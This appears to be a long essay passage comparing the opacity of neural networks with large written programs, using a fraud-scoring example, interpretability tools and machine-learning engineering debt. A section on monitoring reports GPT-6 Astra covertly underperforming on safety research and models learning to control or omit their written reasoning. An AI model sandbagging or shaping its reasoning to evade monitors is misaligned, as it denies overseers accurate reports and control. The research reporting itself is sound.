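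Complexity also contributes to this opacity. One of the networks they discuss has five hidden layers of 300 units each. A signal that passes through one unit in each layer can take 300^5 routes, or about 2.4 trillion. Yet if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are only 4 × 300², or 360,000, weights between those layers, which is fewer than the number of lines in the ATLAS software. Weights and lines of code are not equivalent units, but the comparison suggests that the number of parts cannot fully explain the opacity. A line of code can have a comment, an author and meaningful variable names, all of which a weight lacks.

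Boge and Grünke conclude that neither form of opacity is new to science. Scientists have always relied on instruments and specialist work that they do not fully understand. Richard Feynman admitted that he had never thoroughly understood Freeman Dyson's proofs, which justified Feynman's own diagrams. ATLAS physicists had to compare real data with simulations to learn exactly where the small components in one layer of their own detector were. Researchers can likewise investigate a network as an instrument that they only partly understand.

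They call another kind model-opacity. A network may sort collisions correctly without anyone learning which physical process makes them different. This opacity may be fundamental, because no known procedure leads from a pattern the network finds to its explanation. It also predates neural networks. Johann Balmer published a formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen in 1885, and physicists could not explain why it worked until they had quantum theory.

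They grant one difference in practice, which is that nobody can ask a network what led it to a discovery, the way they could ask a scientist. People can now ask a language model such questions, but Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) points out that the model a user talks to has no insight into its own underlying machinery, so its answer may not describe the calculation.

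The historical examples are convincing evidence that this kind of opacity has a precedent, but the payment company cannot use them to estimate how much more of it a network will add.

### What the network has learned

Boge has since moved closer to the difference view. He still thinks that how a network learns is opaque in the same way as a complicated simulation, but he now argues that what it has learned is opaque in a way that simulations are not.

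His main example is a 2014 experiment by Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson, which Boge and Grünke had already described in detail. The task was to recognise collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy version of the Higgs boson. Ordinary collisions leave the same kinds of particle in the detector, so a program has to tell the two apart by subtler signs.

The programs could use two sorts of input. Low-level inputs are close to what the detector measures, such as a particle's momentum. High-level inputs are quantities that physicists calculate from these because theory suggests they will be revealing. For example, if an unseen particle breaks up into two others with energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta p₁ and p₂, its mass m follows from

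m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²,

in units where the speed of light is 1. If the heavy boson existed, some of the masses calculated this way would cluster around its mass.

The researchers trained deep networks, shallow networks with one hidden layer, and boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no questions. Each was trained on 2.6 million simulated collisions and tested on another 500,000. The deep networks that received only low-level inputs beat the shallow networks and trees that received both low-level and high-level inputs. Adding the physicists' formulas improved the deep networks only slightly, so the networks had apparently extracted from the raw measurements most of the information that the formulas provide. The deep networks did worse with only the high-level inputs, so the measurements must also have contained useful information that the formulas leave out.

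Boge argues that nobody could read the training program and find out what makes the trained network successful. People who train a network start with data, which contains the regularities that make it successful, and they never have to describe those regularities. A simulation, by contrast, starts with a description of the thing being simulated, and whatever determines its output is somewhere in the algorithm.

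Researchers can sometimes work out afterwards which quantities a network relies on. In an experiment that Boge and Grünke describe, physicists removed the information about a hypothetical particle's mass from the data, and the network then did no better than guessing. But they knew which quantity to remove because they had simulated the particle themselves. If a network found an unexpected pattern in real collisions, physicists might not know what to remove.

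Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, objects to Boge's claim that this opacity is unique to deep networks, since people have similar difficulty with other learning methods. That seems right, but it does little to weaken the difference view, because learned models would still differ from written programs if all large learned models had the problem and written programs did not. A more serious difficulty is that the boundary between the two is blurred. The ATLAS software is a written program, but it includes curves fitted to data, some of which nobody can derive from theory. Those curves have a known place and purpose in the program, however, so physicists at least know which parts they don't fully understand.

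### Size or training?

Søgaard asks which properties of a network are enough to make it opaque, and he distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot, in general, say why it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters, the numbers set by training, came from the training data.

He then takes a model that is easy to understand, adds one property that networks have, and considers whether the model becomes opaque. Nonlinearity, which means that effects are not proportional to inputs, does not make a model opaque by itself, since people understand small decision trees and simple tax systems with thresholds. A model can also use continuous numbers instead of yes-or-no values and stay clear, as a rule about people above a certain height and age does. He also thinks it doesn't matter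 that units inside a network have no defined meaning. They combine other quantities, much as mass combines volume and density, and a small model with a few combined quantities remains readable.

Size can make a model opaque, because nobody could follow a decision tree with a million nested questions. Søgaard therefore attributes inference-opacity to size, and knows of no small model that has it. He attributes training-opacity to learning from small batches of data in sequence. If two identical copies of a network learn from the same data in a different order, different examples will influence each copy. This can happen even in a network with only two parameters.

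Søgaard's argument about undefined meanings is the weakest because it relies on a convenient example, mass. People had already named mass and knew what it was useful for, but most of the combinations inside a large network have no name. The test also shows only whether a property is sufficient for opacity. A million-question tree and a million-weight network both count as opaque, although each question in the tree refers to an identifiable input. His results are therefore compatible with a network being harder to understand than a written component of the same size.

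### A choice by designers?

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, rejects the idea that some computer systems have to be inscrutable. He argues that whoever decided a system was fit for a purpose must have had grounds for the decision, which other people can examine. In his view, a system can be understood through its design goals, or through its inputs, outputs and effects, without an account of every step in between.

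The news organisation ProPublica learned something important about COMPAS, a risk score that supports bail decisions in the United States, by studying its outcomes. ProPublica found that black arrestees wrongly received high-risk ratings nearly twice as often as white arrestees.

Kroll admits that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand. He blames developers who apply learning to data without deciding what the result should capture, and he calls using inadequate technology malpractice. He also argues that engineers can make any computer system reproducible, even one that uses random numbers, by keeping the necessary records.

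If the payment company kept the starting weights, the data and the order in which the data was used, it could repeat the training exactly. This would remove part of the training-opacity that Søgaard describes, but the company would not understand the training just by repeating it. For a network with a billion weights and a million training steps, the full record could contain 10^15 adjustments.

Designers may also have less choice than Kroll suggests. Lo observes that programmers cannot write driverless-car software entirely by hand, because there are too many situations to set out as code. A company in that position may have to use a component it cannot read or go without one. Kroll's method also works best where someone has stated what the component must do, and learned components often lack such a statement.

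Lo thinks outside auditors could examine how a company collected its data and trained its model more easily than they could examine a huge codebase. A company's programmers know far more about a large written program than any outsider does, so the company can hide its intentions in the code. With a learned model, the programmers cannot read the weights either. The code that trains the model is relatively short and often comes from standard libraries, and most of the complexity is in the data.

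This may well be true of auditors who have access. But outsiders become more equal to insiders mainly because insiders know less. The argument is also less persuasive when the data are enormous and private, like the banking records used to train PRAGMA. The company can experiment on its model whenever it likes, but outsiders can do so only if the company gives them access. Lo accepts that his argument depends on rules that require such audits.

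### Four cases

Suppose the payment company could screen its purchases with any of four components.

The simplest example is a regression with ten coefficients. It multiplies each of ten inputs by its coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of fraud. If the coefficient for "first purchase from this device" is 1.5, a new device multiplies the odds of fraud by e^1.5, or about 4.5. An investigator can check any decision by hand, although no person chose the 1.5. With a standard fitting method, the order of the training data normally doesn't affect the coefficients.

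She should still be careful about what the number means. Lo explains that engineers often shrink the coefficients of such a model so that it does better on new data, and this can change which coefficient is largest. She can see from the coefficient exactly what the model does with a new device, but not how much a new device matters in the world, or why. So the model still has some of the model-opacity that Balmer's formula had.

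Next comes a tiny network with two inputs, two hidden units and nine parameters. Let x₁ be 1 if the billing address is abroad and 0 if not, and let x₂ be the same for the delivery address. With suitable weights, the network calculates

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The result is 1 if exactly one address is abroad and 0 otherwise, so the network flags purchases whose addresses do not match. One hidden unit counts the foreign addresses, and the other becomes active only when there are two. Nobody labelled these units, but anyone can work out what they do in a few minutes, so the network is not inference-opaque. It is still training-opaque, because the weights do not show which payments shaped them, and training from a different random start might produce different weights with the same behaviour.

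The other two components are a very large network, such as Ant International's model with about 7 billion weights, and a million-line program. At ten seconds per weight, reading the network would take about 9,700 working years.

| Component | Can an expert say why it gives an output? | Can an expert find out how it came to be this way? | Did people give its parts a meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-coefficient regression | Yes, by hand | Yes, by repeating the fit | Yes, each coefficient belongs to a named input |
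| Tiny network | Yes, by hand | Not from the weights alone | No, but people can work it out |
| Very large network | Not in general | Not from the weights, and a full record would be too long to follow | No |
| Million-line program | Often for one output, but not for the whole | Partly, from comments, old versions and authors | Mostly, though kludges and lost knowledge leave gaps |

The regression and the tiny network are both learned, yet neither is opaque, so being learned is not enough to make a component opaque. Both examples fit Søgaard's view that size is what stops people from understanding how a model reaches its outputs. They also fit his claim about training, but for the tiny network that claim hardly matters to the company, which can see exactly what the component does.

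The large program and the large network are both too big for anyone to take in as a whole, so size alone does not explain the difference between them. A programmer who wants to know why the program refused a purchase can usually find the relevant module, read the names and comments, and ignore the rest. An engineer can inspect every number in the network and still find no smaller part that she understands. Boge's claim about what a network has learned therefore applies to large learned models in general, not just to deep networks, but hardly at all to small ones.

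Boge and Grünke are right that a being with enough computing power could follow all four components step by step. This matters to philosophers who want to know whether the opacity is fundamental, but no one at the company could do it. Kroll's advice also applies to all four, because the company can always state its goals and measure its errors, but it doesn't explain a particular refusal by the large network. Lo's argument is strongest when auditors have to choose between the large network and the large program. It fails for the regression, because the company can understand the ten coefficients and still keep them secret.

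A large learned component mainly lacks the names, divisions and reasons that people use to understand a large program one piece at a time. How much is lost depends on how good those are in the program it is compared with. A well-documented program like the ATLAS software has a clear advantage over a network, but an old program full of kludges, whose programmers have all left, may have very little. The advantage would also shrink if researchers could discover meaningful pieces inside a trained network.

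## Can the inside of a learned component be inspected?

If the payment company refuses an honest customer's purchase, an investigator's options for finding out why depend on whether a large program, a neural network or a human reviewer made the decision.

| What she might try | Large program | Neural network | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source | Yes, one module at a time | She can read the weights, but they have no agreed meaning | No |
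| Ask the author | Often, if the author still works there | Developers can describe the training, but they did not choose the weights | She can ask the reviewer, who may not know the real reason |
| Replay the exact case | Usually, though timing can be hard to reproduce | Yes, with the same model, input and random numbers | No, because the reviewer remembers the case |
| Change one input | Yes | Yes, thousands of times | Only by slipping similar cases into the reviewer's work |
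| Switch off one part | Yes, but the program may just crash | Yes, and the network normally still gives an answer | No |
| Record every internal state | Yes, though this slows the program down | Yes | No |

The network is much easier to experiment on than the person, and in some ways easier than the program. It processes each payment through a fixed series of arithmetic steps, so if the company keeps the input and a copy of the model, it can recompute the internal numbers months later, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. The Amazon outage, by contrast, depended on which of two programs reached a directory first, so running the same code again would usually not reproduce it.

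According to the Crooked Timber essay on Humphreys' idea of opacity, language models have no equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, so engineers learn less from failures. For a single network, though, recording is the easy part. An AI agent takes more work because the company must also keep every database reply and web page the agent read.

One reader of the essay argued that relying on a language model is much like relying on a human expert, whose reasoning is also hidden. Another disagreed, saying that a ruler can at least send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy did something, whereas no auditor could find out how a language model produced its output. This second reader conceded that the ruler's auditor would depend on honest witnesses with good memories. The claim about language models is too strong, because researchers can now trace how models produce some of their outputs.

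### How to trace one answer

Interpretability researchers try to explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal workings. The main obstacle is that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that the network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way around this that they developed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their method looks for more meaningful pieces, called features, and then measures how the features affect one another. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph, which they make as follows:

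1. They train a second network to imitate most of the model's processing using features. The training penalises it for using many features at once. For the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest imitation had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical word or word fragment.
2. They label features by reading the passages of text that activate them. One feature might respond to the word "digital", for example.
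3. They give the model a prompt and note which features are active. Wherever the imitation differs from the original, they add a correction, so that the final output matches exactly.
4. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. Feature s contributes a × w to feature t, where a is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. Adding up all the contributions gives the total input to t.
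5. They remove whatever has little influence on the output, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. This typically cuts the number of items in the graph by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explanation. They then group similar features by hand.
6. They suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, the graph showed several calculations running in parallel. One dealt only with the last digit, where features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to an answer ending in 5. Others estimated the size of the sum, and the results combined to give 95. Nobody programmed this procedure, and it is not the one schools teach.

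The researchers then suppressed the features for the final 6, and the model answered 98. That has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, although using the 6 twice would have given 92. The graph had correctly separated the last digit from the rough size, but it didn't reliably predict the model's exact answer after features were suppressed.

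Addition is an unusually easy case because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. They had mislabelled some features when judging them from ordinary text. For example, they thought a feature that detects "6 plus 9" represented any sum ending in 5. Similar mistakes would be harder to find for a feature that seems to represent a suspicious purchase, because nobody could list every possible case.

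### How often tracing works

Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Other measurements also suggest partial success. Without the corrections, the best imitation of a smaller test model chose the same next word as the original 50% of the time, on prompts that left out the easiest ones. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature, the measured effect on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graphs. Their predictions were reasonably good a few layers further on in the network but much worse many layers on.

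The graphs also have systematic gaps. The original method does not explain the behaviour of a language model's attention layers, which determine which earlier words the model draws information from. In one test, the model had to choose when the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph showed that a feature marking the correct option led to the answer B, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention and include it in the graphs.

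The corrections leave another gap because they have no explanation of their own. The researchers asked the model for password-stealing software in scrambled letters, and it refused. Almost everything in the part of the graph covering the scrambled words was a correction, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. The imitation probably did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. This is a serious weakness for accident investigators, who often need to explain how a system handled unusual inputs.

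A graph normally shows only active features, but sometimes a behavior is caused by a feature that stayed inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them. If these features are suppressed by mistake, the model may invent a fact. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin. An investigator who doesn't know what to compare could miss it.

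Other researchers can check and improve the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making the graphs with popular models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools.

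A newer method needs no imitation, so it avoids the risk that an imitation works differently from the original. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* explains that the method extracts the relevant parts of the calculation from a single run of the model. An earlier version of that paper, *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), reports results from three language models that were given sentences to complete, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In each model, the mechanism for the task changed with the structure of the sentence, although the variants fell into a small number of groups.

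An explanation of one refused purchase may therefore not apply to the next, even if the two look alike to the investigator. She may need a new graph for each kind of case, and first she would have to train an imitation of the company's model or adapt a method designed for text. That work could be worthwhile after a serious failure, but not for thousands of routine refusals. Even a perfect graph would only partly answer Boge's question about what a network has learned, because it would not show which pattern in real payments makes a feature useful.

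### Written reasoning

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research organisation that tests advanced models. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), which draws on 25 expert interviews, separates three tasks: auditing a model before release, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Attribution graphs are too slow and laborious for most monitoring, but many language models produce written reasoning that a person or another model can read immediately.

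These models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. They produce text one fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next, so the working can hold intermediate results that the answer depends on. The working is therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation the model writes later, when asked. But it may still leave out important influences, because the model also does a great deal of calculation between fragments.

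A reader at Crooked Timber describes using a model's written reasoning to find out why it had let through some stories it was supposed to screen out, which hinted at attraction between the characters. According to that reasoning, the instructions covered only explicit sex, and the stories contained none. The model had interpreted the stories correctly, so the remedy was to rewrite the instructions. More systematically, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than looking only at actions and outputs.

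Other experiments show how incomplete the text can be. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These figures probably overstate the problem. In 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the text never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

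Reading more of the reasoning doesn't always help, either. In a security simulation that Exame also reports, one OpenAI model checked records of another's work. It missed 19% of the records containing violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many records there were or why the checker did worse. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses for actions that would have looked suspicious by themselves.

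Sometimes a simple experiment reveals an effect that is easy to miss in a model's written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account of one such case. Staff noticed that the company's GPT-6 Astra model was doing poor work on safety research, for instance by abandoning solutions that worked. In most of these sessions, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks that differed only in their described purpose. The model met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria when the tasks were supposed to advance AI capabilities, and about 10% when they were supposed to be safety research. The comparison didn't explain the cause of the difference.

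### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write down their working to solve hard problems. UK AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without doing so, based on how long it would take a strong student in mathematics competitions. The limit was about 6 minutes for earlier models and about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). As models do more without writing, a reader can learn less about how they reached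 their answers.

Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Early in 2026, OpenAI found that its reasoning models struggled to do this, even when told they were being monitored, but that finding is now out of date. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports a later OpenAI test of whether models could alter their reasoning when instructed to. GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The test does not show how often models do this without instructions.

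Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how models become able to solve problems without writing out their reasoning and to control the reasoning they do write. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can solve more without writing, and some changes to a network's design also increase this ability. One such change, described in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, lets a model compute for longer before it writes each fragment. Later training by trial and reward, or training on text written by other models, can make models better at controlling their reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

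If they are right, the same progress that makes the models useful will also increase this kind of opacity. Developers can partly compensate by looking inside the model. OpenAI now uses probes, small programs that look for warning patterns in a model's internal activity, as the first stage of its monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But a probe can flag only the patterns it was built to detect, and its alarms come without explanations. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work.

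The payment company's scoring network produces only a number, so it has no written reasoning to inspect. Written reasoning would matter if the company also used an AI agent to investigate suspicious purchases.

### When the owner keeps the model closed

Tracing a calculation, switching off a part and recording internal states all require access to the model's weights. A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see them, so it can only change the input and watch the output. It may not see the model's written reasoning either. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed what vendors offered that year, found that OpenAI gives customers summaries of a model's reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic can supply reasoning text, but some of its models leave it out by default.

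Even official testers can face restrictions. Exame reports that, for a time, OpenAI allowed UK AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Renting a model also makes it harder to replay a case. An operations researcher commenting at Crooked Timber points out that vendors can change a model's training, or the software around it, without warning users. If the investigator repeats last month's request and gets a different answer, she may not know whether the model has changed or its output varies at random.

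A company that rents a fraud-detection program written by programmers usually can't read its code either, so the access problem isn't specific to AI. A contract or a law could allow inspection of either the program or a learned model. The payment company could also avoid the problem by running an open-weights model on its own computers, but it would then have to do the work of interpreting it.

### Explaining the component is not explaining the system

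Even if the investigator could explain every score, she might not find out what had gone wrong. Suppose the refused purchase scored 0.97, and an accurate attribution graph shows that the score was high mainly because the customer's device was recorded as new. The customer has used the same phone for three years. The service that stores device histories was overloaded and sent a default value meaning "never seen before", which the network processed as it was trained to.

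To understand the refusal, she has to look at the service, the default value and the cause of the overload. Perhaps customers whose purchases failed kept retrying, and each retry sent the service another request. No part of that loop is in the network's weights. She would face the same problem if the company still used its 40 written rules, since a rule about new devices would also have led to a refusal.

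## Why are the effects of changing a learned component hard to confine?

Suppose the payment company's engineers repair the overloaded device service so that it returns a new value, "unknown", when it cannot find a device's history. If the company still uses its 40 rules, an engineer can search for the ones that mention devices and decide how each should handle the new value. The other rules stay the same. If the company uses a neural network instead, the engineers have to retrain it because its training data did not include "unknown". Retraining can shift every weight, so decisions about purchases from familiar devices may change too.

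### Specifications and interfaces

Engineers keep a large system manageable by designing it so that someone working on one part needs to know little about the others. Each part has an interface, which fixes what goes in and what comes out. Ideally it also has a specification, which states in advance what the part must do for every input it may receive. A sorting program can be specified in one sentence: the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. An engineer can test the program against that specification without looking at the rest of the system, and can later replace it with a faster program that also meets the specification.

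This makes the huge number of possible interactions in a large system less of a problem. If the parts affect each other only through their interfaces, engineers can check each part against its specification and then check that the specifications fit together. Real systems fall short of this ideal, as the Amazon outage showed, but this approach is the main reason people can maintain programs too large for anyone to read.

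In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on their experience at Google to argue that learned components weaken this method. People need machine learning precisely when they cannot code the behaviour they want without relying on data. The payment company can state its aim, which is to stop thieves and let honest customers pay, but it can't say in advance which purchases are fraudulent, which is why it needs a model.

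Learning can also remove existing interfaces between modules. Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues (2018), who studied seven projects in *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning*, point out that the major advances in image and speech recognition came from replacing a series of separate modules with one network trained end to end. This improved accuracy, but engineers could no longer check the intermediate results that the modules had produced.

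### Changing one input changes the other weights

Sculley and colleagues call the first difficulty entanglement, and sum it up as "changing anything changes everything". A small regression shows how this happens. Let x₁ be the number of purchases a card has made in the past hour and x₂ the number of different merchants it has paid, after rescaling both to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The two numbers tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the true risk is

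y = x₁ + x₂.

If the company has only x₁, training chooses the weight w that makes the average of (y − wx₁)² as small as possible. That weight is

w = Cov(x₁, y) / Var(x₁) = (1 + 0.8) / 1 = 1.8.

Of this, 1.0 is the effect of x₁ itself, and the other 0.8 comes from x₁ partly standing in for the missing x₂. When the company adds x₂ and retrains the model, both weights are 1.0. The weight on x₁ has fallen by almost half, although neither x₁ nor its effect on risk has changed.

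The new model's average squared error falls from 0.36 to 0, but the model now depends on the merchant count. If that count disappears and the system fills in 0 instead, the error jumps to 1. Retraining without the count moves the weight on x₁ back to 1.8, which brings the error back down to 0.36.

These adjustments are easy to follow with two weights, but in a large network they occur among millions or billions. Sculley and colleagues extend the principle to training settings and data selection. By contrast, when an investigator adds a 41st written rule, the text of the other 40 stays the same. The new rule may override some of them, but only purchases that meet its conditions can trigger it, and she can list those purchases.

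Averaging the answers of several models does not reliably confine the effects of changing one of them. Averaging works well when the models make different mistakes, so improving one model may make the combined result worse if the other models share its remaining mistakes.

### Dependencies that nobody has listed

A learned component also depends on whatever supplies its data. Standard tools can find where one piece of code uses another before the program runs, but Sculley and colleagues found far fewer tools that trace where a model's data comes from. They imagine a company that changes its product numbers and, during the transition, gives its model both the old numbers and the new ones. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions for those products get worse.

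Fixing one model can introduce errors elsewhere. Suppose the fraud model reports half the true risk for customers in a new market, say 1% when it should be 2%. A second team trains another model to adjust the scores, and it learns to double them. If the first team then fixes the original model, the second model turns a correct 2% into 4%. If a company adds several such adjusting models, each built on the last, it can reach a point where improving any one model makes the overall result worse.

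Other teams may also use a model's output without telling the people who maintain it. Suppose customer service suspends any account with a fraud score above 0.9. The fraud team then installs a new model that ranks purchases more accurately but rarely gives a score above 0.8. The team lowers its own threshold to match and sees fewer losses, but customer service almost stops suspending accounts and does not know why. Restricting access to the scores would prevent this, but engineers in a hurry tend to use whatever data is easiest to get.

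A model can also affect the data it later learns from. When the fraud model blocks a purchase, the company never finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it, so a mistaken block may never show up as a mistake in the data. The company can reduce this problem by allowing a small random share of the purchases it would normally block, though some of them will be fraudulent.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, think such feedback is unavoidable wherever institutions act on a model's predictions. If a prosecutor's office uses scores to decide which cases get attention, the scores affect which witnesses it interviews and which evidence it analyses, and therefore the records used to train the next model. They object to the word "debt" in Sculley and colleagues' title because it suggests that a company could pay the debt off. Their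 argument is convincing for the prosecutor's office, but a written rule for ranking cases would change the records too. The rule, however, stays the same until someone rewrites it, whereas routine retraining builds the effects of past decisions into the model without anyone choosing to.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Without a full specification, engineers usually judge a model on held-out data, meaning past cases kept out of training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those models may behave differently in use, and engineers can't tell from the held-out results which one to prefer.

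This can happen in the regression if the correlation is 1 instead of 0.8, so that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data. Any two weights that add up to 2 then fit perfectly. Because the inputs are equal, each step of gradual training changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Weights that start at 0.1 and 0.1 finish at 1.0 and 1.0, while weights that start at 0.6 and −0.4 finish at 1.5 and 0.5. Both models have zero error on held-out data. If x₁ and x₂ later become unrelated, the first model still has zero error, but the second has an average squared error of 0.5.

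D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They trained 50 image-recognition networks on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. On the standard test, the networks averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pixelation made all of the networks less accurate, and the much wider spread shows that an arbitrary seed partly determined how much accuracy each one lost.

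*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports repeating the experiment in other fields. The seed affected how well eye-disease models coped with a type of camera missing from their training data, and how much language models relied on links between gender and occupation. The researchers found substantial variation in every field they tried, which suggests that the problem is common, although they chose tests they expected to matter in practice rather than a random sample of uses.

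The payment company would face this problem whenever it updated its model. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations based on medical imaging to show that researchers need stronger evidence to claim one model is better than another once they account for differences between random seeds. If the company compares a single training run of the old model with a single run of the new one, part of the difference in their scores may be due to chance.

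Training several models and looking for disagreements might reveal missing requirements, but agreement would not prove that the requirements were complete. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) studied language models that write code from incomplete instructions. Each model wrote ten programs per task. In one collection, all ten behaved indistinguishably on 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the version of the tasks. On those tasks, the model had settled on one reading of the instructions, and nothing in the programs showed that other readings were possible.

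D'Amour and Heller recommend stress tests for the conditions that matter in use, such as new cameras. Each test extends the specification by adding a requirement that the ordinary test left out, but engineers still have to think of a condition before they can test for it.

### Failures that raise no error message

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it receives in use. Training reduces the average error on one set of cases, and a held-out test estimates the error on new cases of the same kind. Neither limits how large the error can be on cases of a different kind.

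The original regression, which uses only x₁, has an average squared error of 0.36 when the correlation between purchases and merchants is 0.8. Suppose thieves begin making many purchases from a single merchant, and the correlation falls to 0. The risk is still exactly x₁ + x₂, but the model's error rises to 1.64. An engineer who monitored only the model's input would see nothing unusual, because x₁ on its own looks the same as before.

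Distribution shift differs from underspecification because it can hurt every model the training process might have produced, as it does here. Underspecification means that some of those models would have performed better than others in the new conditions, and the company had no way of telling which.

The software may not report an error in either case. A network can multiply and add any numbers it receives, so if a supplier starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros, the network still returns a score between 0 and 1. A written rule that refuses purchases above 1,000 would also process the cents without an error, but an investigator who sees it refuse a €12 purchase knows that something is broken. If the network refuses the same purchase, she may take it for an ordinary mistake, because she expects most of the payments it flags to be legitimate. The company therefore has to look for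 changes in the network's error rate, and it may have to wait weeks for customers to dispute the frauds the network missed.

Testing the component more thoroughly on stored data may not be enough either. In climate modelling, for example, researchers have been unable to tell how the whole model would behave from a learned component's good scores on its own.

### Written software has hidden dependencies too

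Programmers know one version of this problem as Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. The law holds that if an interface has enough users, every observable behaviour of the system behind it will have users who depend on it, even if the documentation doesn't promise that behaviour. For example, a program may happen to return customer records in alphabetical order. Other programs start to rely on that order, and fail when a faster version returns the same records in a different order.

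Sculley and colleagues accept that ordinary software has such problems, and note that programmers already had the term "visibility debt" for undeclared users. One of their examples is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. They also estimate that learning code may make up at most 5% of a mature machine-learning system, with the rest connecting it to data and other programs. Many of the system's hidden dependencies may therefore be in code that people wrote.

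A specification still helps when somebody discovers a hidden dependency. If other teams relied on records being in alphabetical order, which the documentation never guaranteed, the maintainers can tell them to sort the records themselves. But the documentation for a fraud score may guarantee little more than a number between 0 and 1, so everyone who uses the score has to rely on undocumented behaviour. Retraining the model may then change almost every score slightly.

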